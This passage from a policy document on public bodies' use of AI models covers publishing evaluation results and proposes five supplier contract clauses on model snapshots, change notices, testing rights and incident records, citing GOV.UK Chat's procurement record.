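The public needs the total test results and a few example questions. If the department kept every question secret, outsiders could not judge whether the test was any good. The oversight body could partly solve this problem by running the private questions itself and publishing its score beside the department's. A large gap between the scores could indicate tuning, or only that the two sets of questions were not equally difficult.

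### What the contract has to cover

A public body can provide a contact and the dates of its tests without anyone's permission. It can look up a retirement date if it knows the snapshot and the host. The other fields may depend on companies that have no duty to help, especially where a software firm stands between the public body and the model. These five contract clauses, also a proposal, would cover most of the gaps:

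1. The supplier names the exact snapshot and host of every model in the service, including models that its subcontractors use, and states whether each is pinned.
2. The supplier gives at least 14 days' notice of its own planned changes and logs urgent ones within one working day. It passes on notices from the provider and host within two working days.
3. The public body may publish the register fields, apart from any details that the contract lists as confidential.
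4. The public body, and testers it approves, may test the finished service and publish the results.
5. After a fault, the supplier helps to find the cause, preserves the relevant records and keeps the previous configuration available for comparison for as long as the host allows.

The first clause supports the snapshot and alias fields, the second supports the change log, and the fifth supports the incident log. The fourth is needed for test results because some providers' standard terms restrict benchmarking. A clause in the software firm's contract cannot override those terms, so the firm would have to get the provider's permission or choose a different model.

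None of these clauses would help when the supplier itself is not informed, for example when a host changes its serving software without telling customers. The second clause would still prevent a common failure, in which the supplier receives a notice but nobody at the council hears about it.

A small council has little chance of renegotiating the standard terms of AWS or OpenAI. It has more influence over the local firm that wants its business, and that firm controls the prompt, the choice of snapshot and the automatic upgrades. A national purchasing body could negotiate the host's terms once on behalf of many councils.

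GOV.UK Chat's record does not show whether the government has rights like these. It lists the procurement procedure as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle" and records that Anthropic provided advice and engineering support, but it gives no terms on model changes, testing or publication. The government could publish those terms without revealing the price.
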